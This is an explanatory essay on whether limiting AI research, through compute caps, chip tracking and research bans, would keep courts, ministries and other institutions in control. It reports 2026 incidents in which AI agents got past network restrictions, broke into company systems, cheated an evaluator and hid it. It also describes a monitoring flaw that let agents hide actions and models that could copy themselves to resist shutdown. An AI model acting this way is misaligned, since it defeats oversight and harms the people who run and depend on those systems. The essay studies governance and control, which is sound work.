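# Is Controlling AI Research Enough to Keep Institutions in Charge of Society?

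## What does institutional control mean, and which part of AI would a research restriction cover?

Controlling AI research means limiting or halting the work that makes AI systems more capable. People who favour it give several reasons. One is safety, in the narrow sense of preventing a system that nobody could switch off. A political reason is that a halt might help courts, legislatures, ministries and the press go on settling most of the questions a society has to decide collectively. Whether it would be enough to keep institutions in charge depends on what institutional control requires and how much of AI a limit on research would cover.

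The question became pressing in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) got past network restrictions during tests at the developer OpenAI and broke into parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. The paper also reports that in September the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that AI development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

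### Institutions and control

An institution is a lasting body or practice with roles and rules that others accept as binding. A court is an institution, and so is a free press, although no single organisation runs it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) stress that an institution can also adapt to new circumstances within its hierarchy of authority while staying legitimate, so that people continue to accept the knowledge it produces and the actions it takes. A court whose rulings everyone ignored would hardly be an institution, even if it kept its building and staff.

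Institutional control exists when identifiable people in institutions have the information, authority, independence and time to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop it and, where possible, reverse it. This closely follows the definition in Rosenbacke and colleagues, who deliberately set a high bar. A right to warn, audit or publish a report is not control in their sense, because it leaves the decision with somebody else. They also want the person who holds the power to answer for not using it. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

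Any one of the four conditions can be missing while the rest look sound. Time was the weak point at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Starbucks in South Korea in May 2026 in which information was missing. An AI tool had reportedly written a marketing slogan that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement, because the promotion began on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The slogan reached the public despite a four-stage approval process in which seven people formally had the power to reject it. Some of them had signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

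The last of the four powers, reversal, is sometimes unavailable. When nobody can undo a decision, control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain that decision beforehand.

Technical control, as distinct from institutional control, is people's ability to monitor, limit or switch off an AI system. Institutional control depends on it, since a minister with full legal authority over a system can do little if thousands of private computers already run copies of it. But technical control does not guarantee institutional control. A ministry may have a working off switch but no one with the authority to press it, or the only person with that authority may learn of the problem a year late. Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss institutional control and assume technical control, which is a large assumption. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. That is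 a reason for some caution about their remedies, but less of a reason to doubt their definition, which closely resembles ideas in older theories of public accountability.

Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. This requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to handle whatever conditions arise. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year has a complete loop but can't control the temperature. The parts of an organisation must also work towards the goals of the whole. Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a ministry may gain more control over its caseload while the people who depend on it lose control over their own affairs.

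The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ on an office that can switch its software off but cannot do its work without it. The office is in control if the test is the power to stop, but not if the test is whether it can reach its goals. Chin and colleagues' account seems better here, because the power to stop is worth little if using it would halt the office's work. Their account also covers cases in which people lose control without any machine gaining it, such as courts that have to sift large amounts of cheaply fabricated evidence. However, it is so broad that almost any failure to reach a goal counts as some degree of lost control, and they acknowledge that such losses have existed for a long time. The four powers are the more usable test for judging an institution, provided that "stop" includes being able to carry on working afterwards.

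### From the laboratory to the benefits office

We can see what a restriction on research would cover by following one AI system from beginning to end. Suppose a welfare office eventually uses it to help staff choose which claims to check for fraud.

AI development begins with research, in which people look for better algorithms and better ways to use data. The next stage is training, the computation that produces or improves a model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training,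 developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise bad ones. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it.

A research restriction acts on these early stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

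The plan also bans research into better general-purpose algorithms, because a limit on the size of training runs would not by itself stop capabilities from growing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at the lower limit would match the capability that a run at the upper limit produces today.

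The strictest restriction is a freeze, which stops all research that raises general AI capability but leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues' plan is somewhat looser. It permits smaller training runs and makes explicit exceptions for particular applications such as self-driving cars.

Once the weights exist, the developer may keep them and sell access over the internet, or may publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Nobody can recall a model after publication, so any control over that decision has to come beforehand. A research freeze that began the following day would not affect the model's availability. Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities either. Other developers can train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and some have done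 it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation does not directly advance the frontier, because the student needs a stronger model to copy, but it spreads abilities that frontier models already have.

The model needs a harness to be useful to the benefits office. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "scaffolding"). Here the harness connects the model to the claims database, lists the signs of fraud to look for and turns the model's answers into a risk score. When a clerk opens a file, the model runs and a score appears. Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would check whether large groups of chips were being used for training or inference, and would allow inference on existing models.

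The last stage is adoption by the office itself, which a restriction on research does not cover. Adoption is a small part of what economists call diffusion, the spread of a finished technology through firms, public bodies and households. The office signs a contract, managers rewrite the procedures around the score, and new staff learn the job with it. In time, the office may decide that it needs fewer investigators.

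A research freeze would apply roughly until a model's weights are finished, but the boundary is blurred in places. Building a harness for a benefits office is an ordinary application, which a freeze would allow. Research into new general methods for making agents more capable might well be covered, depending on the wording. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, often by further training, so the drafters would have to specify whether routine corrections count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the moment of use, rather than from larger models alone. This shifts some of the progress towards work that a freeze would leave open.

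The boundary would have to move if somebody has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would then have to control inference as well as training. They add that such controls would be more invasive, and their own plan does not include them.

### Influence without loss of control

Suppose two benefits offices use the same model, harness and score, and the staff in both follow the score nineteen times out of twenty.

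In the first office, investigators still read a sample of files without seeing the score, so they have some idea of how often the score is wrong. A claimant can ask a caseworker to reconsider, and the caseworker can change the outcome without permission. The contract allows the head of the office to suspend the software, and the old procedure still works, though slowly. In the second office, the investigators left some years ago, and nobody would get paid if the software stopped working. The payment system will not release money on a claim with a high score, and a caseworker who disagrees can only add a note. The supplier keeps the records that would show errors.

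The score influences both offices, but only the second has lost control. How often staff agree with the score doesn't show which office has lost control, because agreement nineteen times in twenty could mean that the score is good or could result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A better test is whether the office could stop using the score next month and still pay the right people on time.

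Chin and colleagues use the Swedish payments company Klarna as a case, and it went through something like this test. Its AI assistant reportedly handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna slowed its hiring and its workforce shrank. Service on unusual cases then got worse, the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far, and the company began to hire again. Klarna had temporarily lost some of its capacity but had not permanently lost control. It could restore that capacity by hiring because many people know how to answer a customer's complaint. An office that needs experienced fraud investigators might find this harder if every such office in the country had let them go.

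### Necessary, sufficient, and the two dangers

A restriction on AI research is necessary for institutional control if institutions would lose control without one, and sufficient if the restriction alone would let them keep it. A measure can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a lock on the front door may be necessary to keep burglars out, but it is not sufficient if they can get in through the windows.

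Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it when the paper was written. They do not say that it would also keep ministries and courts in charge of public life, and they list unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power among the problems that world leaders would have to work on during the halt.

They are concerned about a sudden loss of control to future systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but its evidence stops before December 2025, and the break-in at Hugging Face came the following summer. That incident does not meet the description, since people stopped it. Still, a scientific panel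 set up by the United Nations concluded, as Rosenbacke and colleagues do, that stopping it offers no assurance about more capable systems.

The other danger is that institutions slowly hand one task after another to systems that exist today, often for sensible local reasons, until the second benefits office is the normal kind. Some writers call the wider process gradual disempowerment. It requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile machine. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control "is not taken by AI but given away ...". Hartzog and Silbey go much further and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", because the systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. They base their argument on how the systems work and what uses they encourage. That can make such a decline plausible, but it gives little evidence of how fast it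 would happen or how many institutions would notice and turn back, as Klarna did.

A restriction on research would act directly on the source of the sudden danger, unless a sufficiently dangerous model already exists. It would not restrict inference, harnesses or adoption, which give rise to the slow danger. It could reduce that danger only indirectly, by preventing the development of more capable systems, to which offices would be tempted to hand over even more.

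## How would restricting AI research protect institutions?

An institution has control over a decision it cannot undo only if it can stop that decision from being made. People who want to restrict AI research believe that the decision to train a sufficiently dangerous model cannot be undone, because no court or ministry could later be sure that every copy had been deleted.

The most recent version of the argument is Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), which asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to see it as too dangerous. This is a narrower question than whether they should restrain it now. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues, which he takes as his model, so the two works are not independent support for the argument. The idea is a few years older. *An international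 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was already a draft of a worldwide moratorium, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mainly recommended a more modest step, preserving humanity's option to halt, because there was too little political will for a halt itself. Someone could accept this recommendation and still think that a halt today would be a mistake.

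### Why act before a dangerous model exists?

The argument starts from the concern that AI could advance faster than institutions can respond. A regulator has to notice a problem, gather evidence and hear objections before it acts, and international agreements take far longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty, intermittently for nine years. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that a very fast transition to advanced AI would make its risks worse, because the world would have less time to prepare. This could happen if AI can do AI research, so that each system helps to build a more capable successor. Scher and colleagues think such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

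This is a forecast about future systems, and the closest evidence from real ones is the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents broke into both companies' systems, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly.

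The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the agents gives no assurance even about today's systems, and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the case by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglecting established rules on corporate liability. If they are right, the incident is a strong reason to hold companies to account but only a weak reason to restrict research. The panel concedes part of this, since the immediate lesson it draws is about neglected cybersecurity basics. But it is more concerned that current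 training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Liability works well for harm that a company can pay for afterwards, and it may also deter carelessness, but it works badly for the irreparable harm that worries Barnett. The incident did not involve such harm. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the agents' weights continued to run on OpenAI's own computers. People could stop the agents because they knew where the weights were.

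Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used in AI) to train, but only a few to run afterwards. Serving millions of customers takes many more than a few, but someone who wants to do harm may not need millions of customers. A few chips fit in a cupboard, while a site with 100,000 is hard to hide because of its size and the electricity it draws. A government that wants to restrain AI would therefore do well to act at the training stage, where the technology is large and expensive.

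A further premise is that nobody can verify the deletion of a model, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save the model repeatedly. An outsider might extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do so much more easily. Even a government that destroyed every copy could not prove this to a rival, so the rival would have a reason to keep a copy of its own. Disarmament is easier to verify for chemical weapons, because inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that governments declared.

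If all this is right, a government can be confident of restraining a dangerous model only before somebody trains it. The reasoning seems sound except for its use of the word "dangerous", which Barnett defines broadly to include models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that people could modify to do either. He assumes that no existing system meets this definition. That is easy to believe for models that could directly cause a catastrophe, but harder to establish for models that help with AI research. Scher and colleagues were more cautious in August 2025, writing that existing systems did not "obviously" seem capable of advancing superintelligence much. If a model already in use meets the broad definition, a limit on training would come too late to restrain it.

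### How the regime would work

Barnett's regime has the same parts as the draft agreement, but he leaves the numbers open. The draft gives specific numbers, which it describes as best guesses.

The regime starts with limits on computation. Besides banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval from 10^22, the draft sets a limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they could stop large-scale efforts to improve them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in.

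A developer who wanted to train a model between the two main limits would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and training could start only with their written approval. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

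These limits would do little if people could train AI in secret, so governments would also control where chips are kept. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and list these clusters and bring them into monitored facilities, and would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

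Inside the facilities, inspectors would look for prohibited training. They could use cameras and power meters, or rerun a declared task to see whether it gave the declared result. A simpler method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data centre with slow enough cables can run existing models but can't efficiently train large new ones. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

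New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Monitors would follow each chip from the factory to its installation, and production would stop at any factory where they could not do this. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy the chips, which would give them a reason to join.

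The most intrusive part of the draft restricts research into better general-purpose algorithms, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary in this case.

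The United States and China would both have to accept these restrictions because, by their estimate, a pause by the United States alone might last only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The two countries would therefore form the agreement's first executive council, decide by consensus and inspect each other. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Two separate issues are who could order such a halt today and the danger of giving two governments this much power over everyone else's computers.

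### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. He sorts them into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Owners evade chip monitoring |
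| Training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and heavier use of inference | Training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of autonomous models | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspection; weak enforcement |

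The hardware group covers ways of losing track of chips. Smugglers leave few records, states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and armies may refuse to open their data centres to inspectors. Most of the world's chips now sit in a few large buildings, but that doesn't help much, because whether someone can train a model in secret depends on the absolute number of chips elsewhere.

The developments in the threshold group would make the limit on computation much less effective even if the chips stayed where they are. Better algorithms would do this, as would methods that let many small clusters work together as one large one. A new approach to AI might need far less computation than current methods. Models can also become more capable by running for longer on each problem, which a limit on training would not restrict. Barnett thinks this last development may be manageable if dangerous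 amounts of inference need large clusters, which the regime would monitor anyway.

The regime exists to prevent the third group. If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model but kept it private, governments would at least have to monitor that company's inference from then on. If the company published the weights, people could probably run the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The hardest case is a model that can copy itself to new computers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, considered countermeasures as drastic as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be sure to work.

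The regime could fail politically even if it remained technically feasible. Voters may come to rely on AI and resist limits on it, companies may lobby against those limits, and a war between the United States and China would rule out joint inspections.

All five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve something people can copy, such as an idea or a file. This is plausible, since governments have sometimes recovered stolen goods but have had little success suppressing a method once it is published. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, however, and those for political developments seem a little generous. "Reversible" there means only that leaders could change their minds, which won't help them if somebody has already published a dangerous model.

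Barnett adds that there may be no warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what abilities a model will have before it is trained, so he advises governments to act early. One could have used this reasoning alone to justify a halt in almost any recent year. It is more persuasive for the measures he recommends, which stop well short of a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, steer small buyers towards renting chips over the internet instead of owning them, fund better monitoring, require reports on capabilities and begin talks with rivals. If these measures cost as little as he believes, governments can justify them without knowing whether the danger is real.

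### How quickly would a limit wear away?

Algorithmic progress deserves a closer look because it would weaken the regime even if everybody obeyed the rules on chips. Suppose that somebody owns exactly 16 H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft gives each chip a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of it. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so in a year the cluster performs

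16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations with today's methods, about 500 times what the cluster can do in a year. Nobody knows the true figure. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the cluster could train the model in a one-year run after ln 500 / ln *g* years.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of *g* = 3, which gives about 5.7 years. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, and a value of 60 gives only 1.5 years. In both cases, the owner could then begin a training run that lasts another year.

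The calculation assumes steady progress, but real progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. The calculation also leaves out memory, which could limit a small cluster, and assumes that the owner learns of every improvement as soon as somebody discovers it.

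The exact speed of the chips makes little difference. Scher and colleagues use more optimistic settings (lower precision and 50 percent of peak speed) and calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, the cluster performs 5 × 10^23 operations a year, and the waiting times fall to 4.8 and 1.3 years.

Changing the size of the permitted cluster makes little difference either. According to the draft, governments might have to lower the limit from 16 chips to 8, but at threefold progress a year this would add less than eight months to the wait. If 100 owners could secretly pool their 16-chip clusters, however, the wait would drop from 5.7 years to about a year and a half. The draft forbids such pooling, and its research ban covers the methods that would make it work well.

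The rate of progress matters far more than anything else in the calculation. If a ban on research slowed it from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the wait would grow from 5.7 to about 15 years. The restriction on research is therefore the main reason the limits on chips would stay useful. This effect also explains why Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

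### Could rivals check on each other?

Nuclear arms control is the strongest evidence that such inspections are possible. Inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years of START. The two sides also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment to play it back. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile factory. Washington and Moscow deeply distrusted each other throughout, and Barnett infers that Washington and Beijing might accept something similar if they were frightened enough.

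The precedent shows that rivals can accept each other's inspectors, but it is less reassuring about whether inspections would catch enough violations. START limited each side to thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. Scher and colleagues, however, want an AI agreement that never fails. They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread, and they concede that precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work for AI.

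Inspectors would find large clusters of chips more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On the assumptions used above, about 80 chips could reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24 operations in a year, so somebody could break the agreement's central rule with a cluster that Scher and colleagues expect to be hard to detect. This would matter little at first, since developers had already exceeded 10^24 many times by 2025 without catastrophe, but it would matter more each year as algorithms improved.

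*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the checks could work. This working paper, led by RAND researchers, draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one kind to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, and a cheat would have to get past all six.

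Baker and colleagues are optimistic about what verification could eventually achieve, but cautious about what it can do now. States could set up the layers that depend on people fairly soon, although nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government. Governments could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms are two to five years away, and would rely on on-site inspectors until then. The six layers also cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because checks on smaller clusters would intrude on ordinary users. The draft agreement sets its threshold at 16 chips, far below the size of cluster that Baker and colleagues know how to verify.

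Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures that could support a halt and rate how ready each one is. Fifteen, including periodic inspections of data centres and the tracking of chip shipments, face no technological hurdle. Twelve need significant further effort, and eight don't yet have a working prototype. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examined for halting or restricting AI rely on some of these eight.

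A simpler plan, stopping the production of new AI chips, would avoid several of these problems. Each government could check from a distance whether the other's factories were running. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or research. That seems too hopeful, because at the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 10^27 operations in a year, ten times as many as the imaginary dangerous model needs. The plan works only if dangerous AI requires much more computing power than already exists, or if governments also restrict existing chips.

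Verification looks feasible for very large training runs if both governments truly want it. It looks much weaker for small clusters and for research. An interviewer may not notice that a scientist is lying, and a state that won't open its military data centres probably won't open its secret laboratories either. This is a serious problem because the regime depends most on restricting research, which is among the hardest parts to check. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, tracking human scientists would achieve even less.

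### Protection from new systems

Even if the regime worked perfectly, it would protect institutions only from systems that nobody has trained yet, and its supporters claim little more for it. Inference on existing models would continue, partly because Barnett wants to limit the economic and political harm from restraint. The cluster limit would hardly affect inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the leading open-weight models, so private owners could keep running those models without telling anyone.

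Barnett discusses society's growing dependence on AI mainly as something that would make governments less willing to restrain further development. But that dependence is a problem for a ministry or a court even if nobody trains a better system.

Scher and colleagues claim that a halt would also help indirectly, by giving world leaders years to work on the other problems that AI causes. This is probably the best reason for someone who cares mainly about institutions to support a restriction, even if they doubt the more extreme predictions about superintelligence. Courts and legislatures are slow, and they would be better able to write rules for a technology that was not changing. But the agreement does not oblige anyone to write them. If a benefits office could not pay its claimants when its software stopped, an inspector visiting the data centre behind it would have nothing to report, because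 the facility would be approved and the model would be an existing one.

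## Who can stop AI research today?

Several companies halted parts of their own AI development in 2026, but nobody outside a company is publicly known to have stopped one of its training runs. The US government did force one stop, but it applied to two finished models. Barnett's regime would need somebody outside the companies with the power to halt a training run, rather than just advise the company to do so.

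### The companies

A company controls its own computers and employs its own staff, so it can stop its training runs without a law giving it that power. The large developers have written rules about when they should stop, but they can change those rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

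OpenAI paused first, stopping certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pause covered some work on a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. By then smaller training runs had resumed, but the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) were still on hold, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*.

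The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days.

OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system called Control Room, which gives every research task an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies it if somebody has stopped the task. A second model monitors the one in training and can also trigger a stop. The whole process takes at most 35 seconds. If Control Room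 breaks down, the models doing frontier research cannot run until it recovers.

If this works as described, OpenAI has good technical control over its research models, as long as somebody notices the problem. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

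Anthropic's pauses that summer were narrower. The company disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger delay, moving the start of pre-training for the next model from November to January. No security incident prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime, as UA.News noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

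Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But it looks smaller given how fast his company is progressing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

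The people who run these companies have the information and authority to stop a project, and Control Room gives OpenAI's staff more time to act. Their weak point is independence, because they answer to investors and compete with firms that may not stop when they do. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But one day's rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

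### What can an embedded evaluator stop?

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026). Employees could stop a project by collectively refusing to work on it, but signing a statement is a much smaller step.

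Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argues that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like those at OpenAI could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

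Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The second step is legally harder. Amodei concedes that some coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

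Anthropic started the first step in October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

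None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt anything. Amodei describes the job as verifying that the company keeps its commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can impose penalties or withdraw a licence, while METR can only publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count a right to audit as control, so by their standard embedded evaluators have influence over a company but do not control it.

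That influence may still matter. METR published two reviews of Anthropic on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), a co-founder of the company described them as separate from the embedding programme. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have reached this judgement without private data. Anthropic announced its delay less than four weeks later, and the reviews may have contributed to it.

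However, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers go faster, and a full account of why AI research is speeding up would indeed be useful to anyone who wanted to speed it up further. An evaluator that can only publish loses much of its power when the company redacts the evidence, but a public regulator with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

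### Washington

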